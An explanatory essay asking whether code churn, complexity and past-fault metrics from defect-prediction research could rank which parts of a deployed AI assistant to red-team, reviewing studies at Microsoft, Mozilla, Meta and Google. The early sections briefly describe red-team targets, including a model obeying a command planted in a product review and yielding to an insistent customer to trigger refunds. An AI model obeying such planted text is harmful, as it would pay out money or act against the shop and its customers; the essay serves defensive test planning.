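# Can Code Churn, Complexity and Past Faults Show Where to Red-Team a Deployed AI System?

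## What are defect-prediction metrics, and what would it mean to aim a red team with them?

In software engineering, defect prediction means estimating where a program's bugs are before anyone has found them. Pham and Nguyen (2024), in *Defect Prediction with Content-based Features*, describe the aim as identifying the modules most prone to defects, so that engineers can focus their reviewing and testing there. A module can be anything from a compiled program down to a single function. The predictions are based on metrics, which are numbers that are easy to collect, such as how long a file is, how complex its logic is, how often programmers have edited it and how many bugs it has already had.

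Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, to find its weaknesses before others do. Cybersecurity teams were testing computer networks this way long before anyone tested chatbots. An AI red team might try to talk a model into giving dangerous instructions, or hide a command in a document that the model will later read. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), the company now has so many AI products that testing them entirely by hand has become impractical.

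Software testers and AI red teams both have more to examine than they can get through, so they have to choose what to test first. Kim, Zimmermann and colleagues (2007), in *Predicting Faults from Cached History*, note that most software projects lack the time and people to remove every fault before release. Menzies (2025), in *Retrospective*, points out that bugs are not spread evenly through a program, so testers who spend most of their effort on the bug-prone parts will find more bugs. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) similarly argues that because AI risks are broad and resources are limited, teams should set priorities by working out who might attack and how. A red team could also borrow the software engineers' method by scoring each part of the system on its change history, complexity or past faults, then testing the highest-scoring parts first.

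### The parts of a deployed AI system

A customer might tell an online shop's customer-service assistant that a kettle arrived broken. Ordinary code combines this message with the system prompt, a page or two of standing instructions from the shop, and passes both to a language model. The model may trigger a search of the shop's documents, and the code adds the retrieved passages to the model's input. The model may then call the refund tool, a function that pays out money. A content filter checks each reply before it reaches the customer. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the general design similarly, as a prompt, a set of tools, and a loop that alternates between running the model and running the tools.

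| Layer | In the shop's assistant | A failure that a red team might look for |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A language model from an outside supplier | It gives way to a customer who keeps insisting |
| System prompt | Instructions on tone, refunds and forbidden subjects | The rules leave out gift cards |
| Tools and permissions | The refund function and the account it can draw on | It pays out more than the customer spent |
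| Data sources | Search over help pages and product reviews | The model obeys a command planted in a review |
| Content filter | A check on each outgoing reply | It misses abuse in another language |
| Surrounding code | The loop, the logs, the handling of customer records | One customer sees another's order |

Some of these failures come from how layers interact more than from any single layer. The planted review does harm only when the search retrieves it, the model treats it as an instruction and the refund tool acts. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) treats every point where an AI component meets an existing system as a possible vulnerability, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, covers tools, document retrieval and planning as well as the model. The system prompt functions as source code, as *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (2025) observes, but its language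 is ambiguous and the model can respond differently to the same input.

A team must first decide what to rank. Each item in the ranking is called a test unit, and it can be a file, a tool, a prompt, a capability or a type of request. For example, "refund requests from people who claim to be staff" is a good test unit for a red team, even though it isn't contained in any file and passes through every layer in the table.

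### Complexity, churn and past faults

A complexity metric is a number that a tool computes from the code itself. Length in lines is the crudest and, according to Pham and Nguyen, the most common. The best-known alternative is cyclomatic complexity. *A Complexity Measure* (McCabe, 1976) defines it on a diagram of the program, in which each block of code that runs straight through is a point and each possible jump between blocks is an arrow. For a single function, the complexity is the number of arrows minus the number of points, plus two. This is the number of independent paths, which form a basic set of routes from which one can build every other route through the function.

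Nobody has to draw the diagram, because the answer always equals the number of yes-or-no conditions plus one. An IF that joins two conditions with AND counts as two. Suppose the shop's refund tool is this function:

```
def refund(order, amount):
    if order.age_in_days > 30:
        return "too late"
    if amount > 100 and not order.approved:
        return "needs approval"
    pay(order.customer, amount)
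    return "paid"
```

There are three conditions (the age of the order, the size of the refund, the approval), so the complexity is 4. The diagram has nine arrows and seven points, counting the exit, and 9 − 7 + 2 is also 4. Length doesn't affect complexity, so adding twenty lines with no branches would leave it at 4. A short program can still have many possible routes. McCabe's example has only 50 lines, but its 25 IF statements in a row create about 33.5 million routes. Programmers on McCabe's projects had to break up or rewrite most code that scored above 10, a limit that seemed "reasonable, but not magical".

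The refund function never compares the refund with the price of the order, so it will pay back 90 pounds on a 10-pound kettle. Fixing this takes one more condition, which raises the complexity to 5. Cyclomatic complexity counts only the decisions that are in the code, so a missing security check doesn't add to the score. The metric can still be useful, since programmers may well forget more checks in tangled code than in simple code, but a low score on one function is poor evidence that the function is safe.

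Code churn is the amount of code that programmers add, change or delete in a component over a period. It is easy to count because version control systems keep every past version of a file. In *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density*, Nagappan and Ball (2005) count added and changed lines together as churned lines, count deleted lines separately, and divide these counts by a measure such as the component's total lines. If the repair to the refund function adds two lines and the new version has nine, the function's relative churn is 2/9, or 22%. The same two lines in a file of 900 would give about 0.2%.

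Nagappan and Ball found that in Windows Server 2003, raw counts of code churn explained hardly any of the variation in defects per thousand lines, while ratios explained far more. They used eight ratios, some of which serve as checks on the others. Suppose two programs have twenty files each, and programmers changed five files in both. The share of files changed is the same, but if the five files in one program went through twenty changes and those in the other only ten, the first had four changes per changed file and the second had two. Another ratio, churned lines divided by deleted lines, is higher when programmers are building new features than when they are mostly repairing old ones.

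A past-fault metric is a count or rate of the failures that people have already found in a test unit. Kim and colleagues expect past faults to help predict new ones because faults come in bursts. A programmer who misunderstands something tends to make several mistakes at once, in the same function or in functions that usually change with it. Kim and colleagues therefore prefer recent faults to lifetime totals, which adapt slowly and can miss a function whose few faults are all new.

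Counts of past faults are less reliable than they look. In *Using Static Analysis to Determine Where to Focus Dynamic Testing Effort*, Ostrand, Weyuker and Bell studied an inventory system at AT&T, where the change-request form had no field for marking bug fixes. They used the testers' rule of thumb that a change to one or two files was a fix and a larger change was not. A fix that touched two files counted as two faults. A past-fault metric also covers only the faults that somebody found, so a part that nobody has tested will have a clean record. AI teams can build a similar record if they keep their results. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends turning successful attacks into repeatable tests, which would supply data for that record.

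Churn and past faults are process metrics, which are measures drawn from a system's development history. *Predicting fault incidence using software change history* (2000), a study of one very large, long-lived system, found that process metrics generally predicted fault rates better than measures of the code did. A red team usually arrives after the developers have run their own tests, so it deals with what those tests missed. *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (2026) compares bugs that escaped testing with other bugs in C, C++ and Java projects. Process metrics distinguished the two groups better than measures of code structure did, particularly in Java, and the useful ones included churn, authorship and component age.

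All of this evidence is about ordinary software. No published study appears to have used churn or complexity to choose targets for an AI red team. In the closest study, Xu and colleagues computed complexity metrics for 118 components of open-source applications that mix prompts with code, but they compared these metrics with each component's history of bug fixes, edits and contributors rather than with attack results. AI testing already has a rough version of the churn idea. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) advises teams to repeat their exercises, especially after a structural revision of the application. This advice helps a team decide when to test again, but not where to begin.

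### How to score a ranking

Suppose the shop's team has divided the assistant into 100 test units, 10 of which are faulty, but doesn't know which. The team ranks all 100 by some metric, flags the top 20 for testing and finds 6 of the faulty ones. Recall is the share of faulty units that were flagged, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged units that are faulty, 6 out of 20, or 30%. The base rate is the share of all units that are faulty, 10 out of 100, or 10%. Lift compares the ranking with random selection. Twenty units drawn at random would contain two faulty ones on average, and the team found three times as many, so the ranking's lift is 3.

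Testing further down the list usually raises recall and lowers precision and lift. If the top 50 of 100 units contained 9 of the 10 faulty ones, recall would be 90%, precision 18% and lift 1.8.

The base rate also limits how much any ranking can help. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so lift measured in faulty units cannot exceed one divided by the base rate. In the first release of the AT&T system, Ostrand and colleagues counted faults in 233 of 584 files, so even a perfect ranking would have beaten random choice by a factor of only 2.5. By the twelfth release, 120 of 1,740 files had a known fault, which raised the ceiling to 14.5. Nagappan, Zeller and colleagues (2010) list code churn as a predictor of defect-prone components in Windows Vista with 78.6% precision and 79.9% recall, but calculating lift would also require the share of Vista's components that were defect-prone.

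Some of these terms have another meaning in AI testing. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* uses "true positive" and "false positive" for verdicts on whether a single response is benign or a jailbreak (a case where an attacker has got the model past its rules), not for choices about where to test.

Recall is also harder to measure for an AI system than for a program. A researcher who studies ordinary software can wait for bug reports and count them, though they are an imperfect record. The shop's assistant may pass fifty tests on one type of request and fail the fifty-first. The team would have to define "faulty", perhaps as one forbidden reply in 200 attempts, and then test every unit to learn how many are faulty. Lift is easier to estimate, because the team can test some units from the top of the list and some chosen at random, with equal effort on each, and compare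 the results.

### Likely, costly and cheap to find

A ranking can show at least three things: where failures are likely, where they would do serious harm, and where a team can find them with little effort. Defect metrics address only the first. Ostrand and colleagues acknowledged that their own method comes with no guarantee of locating "the most dangerous faults". Their data included severity ratings, but they thought these too subjective to be of much use. Shihab (2012), in *An Exploration of Challenges Limiting Pragmatic Software Defect Prediction*, surveyed more than 100 papers from a decade of work and found that most of the research rarely considered the impact of a defect. Security research distinguishes these questions more clearly. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026) separates predicting a weakness from judging its severity, forecasting whether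 anyone will exploit it, and estimating what that would mean for the owner. Deciding what to fix first is a further step.

How efficiently a team finds bugs depends on the effort of looking. If a 2,000-line file has a 40% chance of containing a bug and a 100-line file has a 10% chance, the long file is more likely to contain one, but a reviewer who reads the short file gets five times the chance of a bug per line. Relative churn partly accounts for effort, because Nagappan and Ball used it to predict defects per thousand lines, and a reviewer's effort grows roughly with the number of lines. A red team's effort doesn't grow with the number of lines in the same way. With automation, a thousand variations on a refund request may take very little effort, while a single test of the document search may require someone to plant a review, wait for the index to update and find a question that retrieves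 it.

The answers to the questions differ most clearly for the refund tool. It is the only part of the assistant that can pay out money, but if nobody has edited its code for a year, it will rank near the bottom of any list sorted by churn, below the instructions on tone that the marketing department rewrites every week.

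## How well do these metrics locate ordinary software bugs?

Ranking by churn would leave the refund tool until late, and whether that is reasonable depends on how closely churn tracks failures. Ordinary software offers plenty of evidence on this, and the usual starting point is the Windows Server 2003 study.

### Relative churn in Windows Server 2003

Nagappan and Ball compared Windows Server 2003 with its first service pack, a bundle of updates from Microsoft. The code had about 45 million lines in 96,189 files, which compile into 2,465 binaries (programs and libraries in the form a computer runs). Microsoft recorded defects by binary, so Nagappan and Ball ranked binaries too. For each binary, they calculated their eight ratios from the changes between the two versions, then compared the ratios with the defects per thousand lines in the service pack.

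The table gives the Spearman correlation of each ratio with defect density. It is 1 if the ratio and defect density rank the binaries in the same order, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. "Lines worked on" are churned plus deleted lines.

| Ratio | What a high value suggests | Correlation with defect density |
|---|---|---|
| Churned lines ÷ total lines | Much of the code is new or altered | 0.88 |
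| Files changed ÷ all files | The changes reached most of the binary | 0.87 |
| Deleted lines ÷ total lines | Programmers took out a lot of old code | 0.80 |
| Weeks of editing ÷ all files | The files were hard to change correctly | 0.73 |
| Lines worked on ÷ weeks of editing | Programmers made many changes quickly | 0.37 |
| Number of changes ÷ files changed | The same files needed repeated changes | 0.29 |
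| Churned lines ÷ deleted lines | The work was mostly new features | 0.29 |
| Lines worked on ÷ number of changes | Each change was large | 0.26 |

Nagappan and Ball then put the measures into regression models and calculated R², the share of the variation in defect density that a model accounts for. R² was 0.052 for a model built on raw counts, such as total lines, churned lines and number of changes, and 0.811 for one built on the eight ratios. A single ratio, deleted lines over total lines, gave an R² of 0.592, and adding the share of files changed raised it to 0.685.

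Dividing churn by component size matters because it can reverse a ranking. Suppose programmers changed 500 lines in a component of 10,000 lines and 300 lines in a component of 1,000. By raw churn, the large component ranks first. Relative churn is 5% for the large component and 30% for the small one, so the small one ranks first.

Nagappan and Ball also used the ratios to classify the binaries as fault-prone or not fault-prone, and got 2,188 of the 2,465 right, or 88.8%. A version that condensed the eight ratios into three combined measures got 89.0%. These figures are hard to judge because they don't report what share of the binaries were fault-prone. They set the cutoff slightly below the average defect density. If 80% of the binaries fell on one side of it, putting every binary on that side would score 80%.

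### Did churn forecast the defects?

Nagappan and Ball checked for overfitting by fitting the model to a random two-thirds of the binaries and predicting the defect density of the remaining 820. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.93, and three more random splits gave correlations between 0.89 and 0.93. These are good results, but all the binaries came from the same service pack. The splits therefore don't test whether the model can rank the next version's binaries before their defects are known, which is what a test team needs.

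Differences in size alone could also produce a correlation across binaries, because defect density and two of the eight ratios are all divided by lines of code. Suppose two binaries of 1,000 and 10,000 lines each have 300 churned lines and 6 defects. The smaller one has ten times the relative churn (30% against 3%) and ten times the defect density (6 per thousand lines against 0.6). The shared denominator can't explain everything, since the share of files changed has a different denominator and did almost as well, although binaries with more files usually have more lines too. The comparison also put the raw counts at some disadvantage, because they were used to predict a ratio.

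Earlier faults may have caused both the churn and the later defects. A service pack consists largely of repairs, and this one contained relatively few new features. A binary with many old faults would have needed many repairs and would probably have had more faults left over. If so, churn was mostly a symptom of bad code, and the editing itself may have done little harm. Nagappan and Ball didn't include earlier fault counts in their models, so their results can't show whether the editing or the earlier faults caused the later defects.

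Someone who only wants to rank Windows binaries doesn't need to know which explanation is right, but the answer matters more for other kinds of changes. If churn predicts faults because repairs accumulate in weak code, rewriting the shop's system prompt after a run of complaints is a warning sign, while rewriting it to suit a new brand voice is much less of one. If editing itself introduces faults, both rewrites are worth testing.

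Later studies of other projects found weaker and less regular relationships. *Co-Change Graph Entropy* (Hrishikesh and Bhardwaj, 2025) examined eight open-source Apache projects. One of its measures, change entropy, is higher for a file that receives a large share of a system's changes and when those changes are scattered widely across the system. Its Spearman correlation with the number of post-release defects ranged from 0.31 to 0.57. These correlations use defect counts rather than defects per line, so they aren't directly comparable with the Windows figures, but they also avoid the shared denominator.

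In *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Defect Prediction*, Shrikanth and Menzies (2020) tested ten common beliefs against the histories of 37 open-source projects. For each release, they compared a file's earlier history with the bugs developers fixed in it over the following six months. Two beliefs had strong support overall, that a commit (a saved batch of changes) is more bug-prone if it adds and removes more lines, and that a file is more bug-prone if its main author wrote less of it. The other eight, including the beliefs that files with more added lines, recent changes or more past fixes are buggier, held in some releases but not in others. Only 24% of the projects had any release that supported all ten beliefs, and in those projects only 10% to 36% of releases did.

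I would expect a red team's first attempt at a churn ranking to look more like these results than like the Windows one.

### Change history against complexity

Process metrics usually predict bugs better than measures of the code itself, as *Predicting fault incidence using software change history* found in 2000. According to Nagappan and Ball, the most successful model in that study added up contributions from all past changes to a module, giving the most weight to large and recent ones.

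*How, and Why, Process Metrics Are Better* (Rahman and Devanbu, 2013) gives the most useful account of why this happens. Earlier results conflicted. Moser and colleagues found that process metrics did better on three releases of Eclipse, a programming tool, while others found code metrics very effective or about equally good. Most of these studies tested their models on the same releases they had used for training. Rahman and Devanbu instead trained each model on one release and tested it on the next, using 14 process metrics and 54 code metrics from 85 releases of 12 Apache projects.

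The models were scored by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen faulty file above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Process metrics did significantly better than code metrics with all four learning methods. Code metrics still scored about 0.8, but adding them to the process metrics did not improve the results.

Rahman and Devanbu argue that code metrics predict bugs less well than process metrics because code metrics barely change between releases. They ranked the files by each metric in two successive releases and measured how similar the rankings were. The correlation was typically about 0.96 for code metrics, while the median for process metrics was below 0.5. Programmers move on to other parts of a system and introduce bugs there, but a long, complicated file stays long and complicated, so a model based on code metrics picks nearly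 the same files each time. Among process metrics, too, those that changed most between releases predicted bugs better than those that stayed nearly constant.

In one of their examples, a programmer edits a file to use a C function that copies any number of characters instead of a similar one that has a limit. The new version can overwrite other parts of memory, but the file has the same length and number of branches as before. The change history does record the edit, with its date and author.

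Rahman and Devanbu also trained models on one project and tested them on another. Both kinds of metric lost accuracy, and code metrics lost more. If a team's own system is too new to have much history, a model borrowed from another project will probably perform below its published score.

#### Complexity and length

Complexity metrics are also hard to separate from file size. A file with ten functions of complexity 4 has a total complexity of 40, and a file with a hundred such functions has 400, though no single function is more complex. Rahman and Devanbu cite considerable evidence that most code metrics, including McCabe's, correlate highly with size. Longer files also tend to contain more bugs because they contain more code. So a complexity score can appear to find bugs when a line count would have worked as well. A fairer test is whether complexity separates faulty files from clean ones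 of similar length.

File size also makes the rankings less useful in practice. Code metrics are best at finding files that were faulty in two successive releases, but these files were larger and had fewer bugs per line than files that had only just become faulty. When Rahman and Devanbu assumed that an inspector could read only 20% of the code, choosing files by code metrics caught not many more bugs than choosing them at random.

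#### Exceptions

Majumder, Mody and Menzies (2020) repeated the comparison on 700 GitHub projects in *Revisiting Process versus Product Metrics* ("product metrics" are measures of the code). The best models built on process metrics had a median recall of 98% and an AUC of 0.95. The figures for code metrics were 44% and 0.54, hardly better than guessing and much worse than in the Apache projects. Process metrics were also about ten times faster to collect. But the relative importance of individual metrics changed dramatically between small samples of projects and the full set, so Majumder and colleagues warn against copying the "best" metrics from a study of a few projects.

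Process metrics don't always predict bugs better than code metrics. Ahasanuzzaman, Oliva and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting post-release defects with knowledge units (KUs) of programming languages*, studied 28 releases of eight Java systems, using 54 code metrics and 5 process metrics. The process model did worse than the code model. A third model, based on how often each file used particular Java features, such as inheritance or exception handling, did better than both, with a median AUC of 0.82. Combining all three sets of measures raised the median AUC to 0.89. The most important measure in the combined model was a process metric, the number of developers who had recently worked on the file. The process model may have done worse simply because five metrics were too few. Researchers have also reported an exception for infrastructure scripts, which set up servers automatically.

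### Bugs that get past the tests

In *Will It Break in Production?* (April 2026), De Rosa and Liguori asked whether metrics could identify the failures in Python programs that earlier testing had missed. This task differs from locating unknown faults, because they started with faults already found and tried to predict which had escaped into released software and which the developers had caught before release.

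Their data contained about 4,500 faults, roughly half of each kind. The escaped ones came mainly from a public collection of bugs in 76 Python frameworks and libraries. For the others, they searched project histories for bug fixes and used clues such as the date of the bug report and whether an outsider had filed it to decide when the fault was found. A manual check of 400 cases agreed with these labels about 95% of the time. They computed 83 metrics for each fault, trained several models, and tested them on 505 faults from a separate benchmark. Ten of the benchmark's 16 projects also appeared in the training data, so the test was only partly on unfamiliar projects.

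The three best models had recall between 85% and 90%. The top one, a random forest (a model that combines the votes of many decision trees), identified 255 of the 284 faults that had escaped, but it also flagged 155 of the 221 that hadn't. It therefore flagged 410 of the 505 faults, or 81%, and flagging that many at random would give an expected recall of 81%. Precision was 62% against a base rate of 56%, a lift of only 1.1.

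De Rosa and Liguori describe their models as safety filters that substantially reduce inspection. I think that is too generous, since a team using the random forest to decide what to inspect would have skipped only 95 of the 505 faults, and 29 of those had escaped. High recall also means little without precision. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a language model that has since been superseded, reached a recall of 99% when given only the code, but it did so by labelling 491 of the 505 faults as escapes.

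Older methods and larger classes (in Python, a class groups related functions and data) were more likely to contain faults that escaped testing. Code with a high density of past bugs was less likely to contain them. De Rosa and Liguori suggest that heavy patching leaves fewer faults hidden. Developers may also test the parts they know to be troublesome more thoroughly. Either way, a long list of known faults may partly reflect good earlier testing, which would make it a poorer guide for a team that starts after those tests.

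### Use at Google and Meta

A ranking of files can be accurate without changing how developers work. Lewis, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?*, deployed a bug-prediction tool across Google and found "no identifiable change in developer behavior". According to Peters (2013), in a review of the study under the same title, Lewis's team first showed volunteers the output of existing algorithms. One was a version of Kim and colleagues' cache of fault-prone files, and another ranked files by their number of closed bug reports. From conversations with developers, the team concluded that a useful tool should suggest something to do, make its reasons obvious and favour files that are causing trouble now. They then improved the bug-report ranking to meet the last two requirements, and blamed its failure on the fact that it still didn't suggest anything to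 do.

Meta has had more success with a score for individual code changes. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024), which Nagappan co-authored, describes a model that estimates how likely a change is to cause a serious incident for users. Its inputs include relative churn, past incidents in the same file or folder, the complexity of the files, and the experience of the programmer who made the change. Meta's records are unusually good because experts review each incident and identify the change responsible, whereas most researchers use the later repair to infer which change caused a bug.

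Abreu and colleagues trained their models on changes up to May 2023 and tested them on 181,052 changes from July to October, of which 305 caused incidents. The production model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to give a probability. They compared it with a language model that they trained further on Meta's code, its past changes and the incidents those changes caused.

| Riskiest changes flagged | Incidents caught by the regression | Lift | Incidents caught by the language model | Lift |
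|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 3.7 | 26.2% | 5.2 |
| 10% | 27.9% | 2.8 | 42.3% | 4.2 |
| 50% | 84.6% | 1.7 | 88.5% | 1.8 |

These gains are useful, and they come from a test on later changes. Precision is still very low because only 0.17% of the changes caused an incident. The regression's riskiest 10% contained about 18,100 changes and 85 incidents, or one incident in every 213 flagged changes. The same lift gives higher precision where failures are more common. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a study at Amazon's streaming service Prime Video, reports that about 5% of commits to production lead to incidents. At that rate, with a lift of 2.8, one flagged commit in seven would lead to an incident. These rates cover failures of every kind, and results for security vulnerabilities alone are generally weaker.

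Meta also compared its models with expert judgement. During a code freeze, a period such as a holiday when a company holds back most changes, Meta used to ask experts to list the parts of the code they considered most important. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) estimates from past records that these lists would have held back 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of incidents, 1.4 times as many as a random selection would have caught. With the same share of changes held back, a model that scored files would have caught 56%, and one that scored whole changes 60.8%. Past incidents were the most important input to both models. A fairly simple model therefore did much better than the experts, though the experts may have been trying to protect the most important code, which isn't necessarily the code most likely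 to break.

Meta used the change model to hold back 16% of changes during its winter 2023 freeze, and developers released about a third of those by giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter, 42% more changes went into the codebase and outages fell by 52%. Mockus and colleagues call the model "enormously effective", but they had no comparison group, and many other things could have changed between the two winters.

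*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports a better experiment on whether the warnings affect what people do. It was a randomised trial on more than 15,000 changes in the riskiest 5%. In the treatment group, the system assigned an extra reviewer and warned the author if they tried to submit the change without approval from that person or another recommended reviewer. Authors could dismiss the warning by giving a reason, or clear it by adding a way to reverse the change safely. Reviewers left more comments and authors made more revisions. The proportion of changes whose final version dropped below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while review time rose by only 0.45%.

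This is close to what Google's developers asked for in 2013, since the warning came with a person to consult and a way to resolve it. The trial doesn't establish that there were fewer incidents, though, because a lower risk score means less risk only if the score is accurate for the revised change.

More recently, Meta has begun using the score to decide which changes need no human review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, say that reviewers can no longer keep up with the amount of code that AI agents produce. A change with a low enough score can enter the codebase without a human reviewer if it also passes several other checks, including a review by a language model. More than 331,000 changes have entered this way, and the changes the system reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate of other changes. One would hope to see a large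 difference, because the system accepts only changes that look safe, many of them routine jobs such as removing unused code. It also isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the risk score rather than the other checks.

Changes to some code, such as code covered by US financial-reporting law, still go to a human reviewer however low the score. The shop could likewise test its refund tool every time, wherever it ranks.

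## Do the same metrics find security vulnerabilities?

The refund tool needs testing every time because someone may try to abuse it, so this is more a security problem than a matter of ordinary bugs. A vulnerability is a fault that lets someone violate a system's security policy. Shin and Williams (2010) point out in *Can Fault Prediction Models and Metrics be Used for Vulnerability Prediction?* that people run into ordinary bugs during normal use, while attackers go looking for vulnerabilities. A vulnerability may cause no trouble until someone exploits it. A customer who asks for 10 pounds back on a 10-pound kettle will never notice that the refund tool would have paid 90.

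Vulnerabilities are also much rarer than bugs. Shin and Williams counted 11,051 files in Firefox 2.0, of which 2,261 (20%) had a reported fault and 363 (3%) a reported vulnerability. A red team also looks for failures that normal use may not expose, so the results for vulnerabilities are a better guide to its chances of finding them than relative churn's success with ordinary bugs.

### Windows Vista

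Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams (2010), in *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack*, tried the usual defect metrics on Windows Vista. Vista had over 40 million lines of code, and by April 2009 the public National Vulnerability Database listed 66 vulnerabilities in it. The researchers treated a binary as vulnerable if Microsoft had changed it in a security update after release.

The metrics correlated only weakly with the number of vulnerabilities in each binary. The highest correlation was 0.29, for the number of edits, followed by about 0.28 for both total lines of code and total complexity, and 0.25 for total churn. These churn measures were raw counts, so the study doesn't show how well relative churn would have done.

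The correlations are low partly because vulnerabilities are rare. Most binaries had none, so they tied for last place, and no metric can reproduce a ranking that consists mostly of ties. If 5% of binaries were vulnerable, even a metric that ranked every vulnerable binary above every clean one would have a rank correlation of only about 0.38.

Zimmermann and colleagues trained models on a random two-thirds of the binaries, tested them on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. The churn model had a median precision of 0.67, though it ranged from 0.17 to 1 across the splits. The model that combined all the metrics had the best median recall, about 0.2, so a team relying on it would have missed about four out of five vulnerable binaries.

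The models did better at picking a few targets. Depending on the metrics, the top-ranked binary was vulnerable in 63% to 84% of the trials, as were 42% to 62% of the top ten. The lift over random selection must have been large, because very few binaries needed a security update, but Zimmermann and colleagues don't give the base rate required to calculate it.

*Challenges with Applying Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2015) reports that Microsoft's product teams had adopted defect prediction but not vulnerability prediction. To find out why, the study repeated the Vista experiment on two Windows releases. Results for binaries were similar, with precision of about 0.75 and recall of about 0.2. But a binary often has more than a million lines, too many to inspect, and engineers wanted predictions for individual source files. For files, precision fell below 0.5 and recall was below 0.2.

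### Firefox and the Linux kernel

In *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics*, Shin, Meneely and colleagues (2011) studied individual files from 34 releases of Firefox and from the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. Each Firefox release had few vulnerabilities, so they merged the releases in groups of three, trained their models on three groups and tested them on the next. Testing on later releases is closer to real use than the random splits in the Vista study. They had only one kernel release, so they trained and tested on different parts of it.

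The study's 28 metrics covered complexity, churn and developer activity, such as how many people had changed a file. In both projects, models that combined all three kinds flagged over 80% of the vulnerable files and less than 25% of the clean ones. Fewer than 5% of the flagged files were vulnerable.

The Vista models had fairly high precision and low recall, while Shin and colleagues' models had high recall and very low precision. Much of this difference probably comes from how readily the models flagged files. Shin and colleagues trained on equal numbers of vulnerable and clean files, which makes a model flag far more files than training on the true, much smaller share of vulnerable files would. They argue that missing a vulnerability can be worse than inspecting a clean file.

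In Firefox, the number of changes to a file alone reached 70% recall with under 25% false alarms in all 80 tests, and the combined models were not noticeably better than the best single metrics. In the kernel, only the number of developers met that standard in more than half of the tests. The best metric for one project may be a poor choice for another.

Complexity was much less useful once Shin and colleagues counted lines instead of files. As with ordinary bugs, it mostly picked out long files. They compared the share of lines an inspector would have to read using a model's predictions with the share needed to find as many vulnerabilities by random selection. Models that used churn, developer activity or all the metrics together saved 16% to 42% of the reading in Firefox. Complexity models saved at most 7% in either project, and at worst required 3% more reading.

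Even the better models left a lot of files to inspect. In one Firefox release, the combined model flagged 2,640 of about 11,000 files. Inspecting one file a day, every day of the year, would take a single security engineer more than seven years.

### Why precision is so low

In both projects, fewer than 1.4% of the files had a known vulnerability. Suppose a project has 10,000 files, and a model finds 85% of the bad ones but also wrongly flags 24% of the clean ones. The table shows the results if 1.4% of the files are bad, as with vulnerabilities here, and if 20% are bad, as with ordinary faults in Firefox 2.0.

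| | 1.4% bad | 20% bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad files | 140 | 2,000 |
| Bad files flagged | 119 | 1,700 |
| Clean files flagged | 2,366 | 1,920 |
| Precision | 4.8% | 47% |
| Lift | 3.4 | 2.3 |

The model is equally good at telling bad files from clean ones in both columns. Precision is ten times lower in the first column only because there are many more clean files to flag by mistake. To reach 50% precision in that column without losing recall, the model would have to cut its false alarm rate from 24% to 1.2%. Lift is higher when bad files are rare, so a ranking with low precision can still be useful, as with Meta's risk scores.

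Shin and Williams tested the effect of rarity directly by relabelling randomly chosen faulty files in Firefox 2.0 as clean until there were only as many faulty files as vulnerable ones. The precision of fault prediction fell sharply, while recall barely changed. With equal numbers of each, the metrics predicted vulnerabilities better than faults.

They also asked whether a model trained only on ordinary faults could find vulnerabilities. The model flagged 33% of all files, which included 74% of the faulty files and 92% of the vulnerable ones. Its precision was 47% for faults and only 9% for vulnerabilities, but its lift was higher for vulnerabilities (2.8 against 2.3). This makes sense because about 80% of the vulnerable files also had ordinary faults, and vulnerable files tended to change more often than faulty ones. In the year before the release, the median vulnerable file changed 11 times,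 the median faulty file 4 times, and the median file with no known problem 0 times.

This is encouraging for a team with many bug records but few security reports, since the bug records may be enough to train a useful model. However, the flagged files contained 67% of the code, and reading that much to find 92% of the vulnerable files is only a modest improvement on choosing lines at random.

True precision may be somewhat higher than these figures, because some apparent false alarms may be undiscovered vulnerabilities. But if security researchers spend more time on large, frequently edited files, the records will make those files look more vulnerable than they are.

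At 5% precision, a team tests about twenty units for each one with a vulnerability, which is practical only if each test takes little effort. An AI red team may get higher precision, because some kinds of attack succeed often, which would raise the base rate.

### What the code does and who can reach it

Churn and complexity don't measure what a piece of code does. Zimmermann and colleagues also trained a model on lists of the other binaries that each binary depended on. Its median precision was 0.60, close to that of the ordinary metrics, but its median recall was 0.40, twice theirs. Their explanation is that dependencies reflect what a program does. Programs that connect to the internet, for example, tend to rely on the same libraries and face similar attacks.

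The idea came partly from *Predicting Vulnerable Software Components* (2007), in which Neuhaus, Zimmermann and colleagues studied the Mozilla project. A component was usually a source file and its header, a companion file that lists what the source file offers to other code. Of 10,452 components, 424 (about 4%) had a known vulnerability. Neuhaus and colleagues looked at which headers each component imported and which functions it called. Of the 14 components that imported a header called nsNodeUtils.h, 13 had needed security fixes. The four components with the most security advisories all dealt with scripting, which lets a web page run its own code in the browser.

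A model based on imports found 45% of the vulnerable components on average, and a model based on function calls had an average precision of 70%, about 17 times the base rate. Neuhaus and colleagues suggest that some jobs are riskier than others, and that imports show which job a component does. They stress that importing a header doesn't cause a vulnerability.

Of the 424 components that had appeared in at least one security advisory, 132 (31%) had appeared in another, while only 4% of all components had appeared in any. They also concluded that past vulnerabilities are a poor guide to future ones, because 292 components had appeared in one advisory and only 132 in two or more, but that comparison doesn't support the conclusion.

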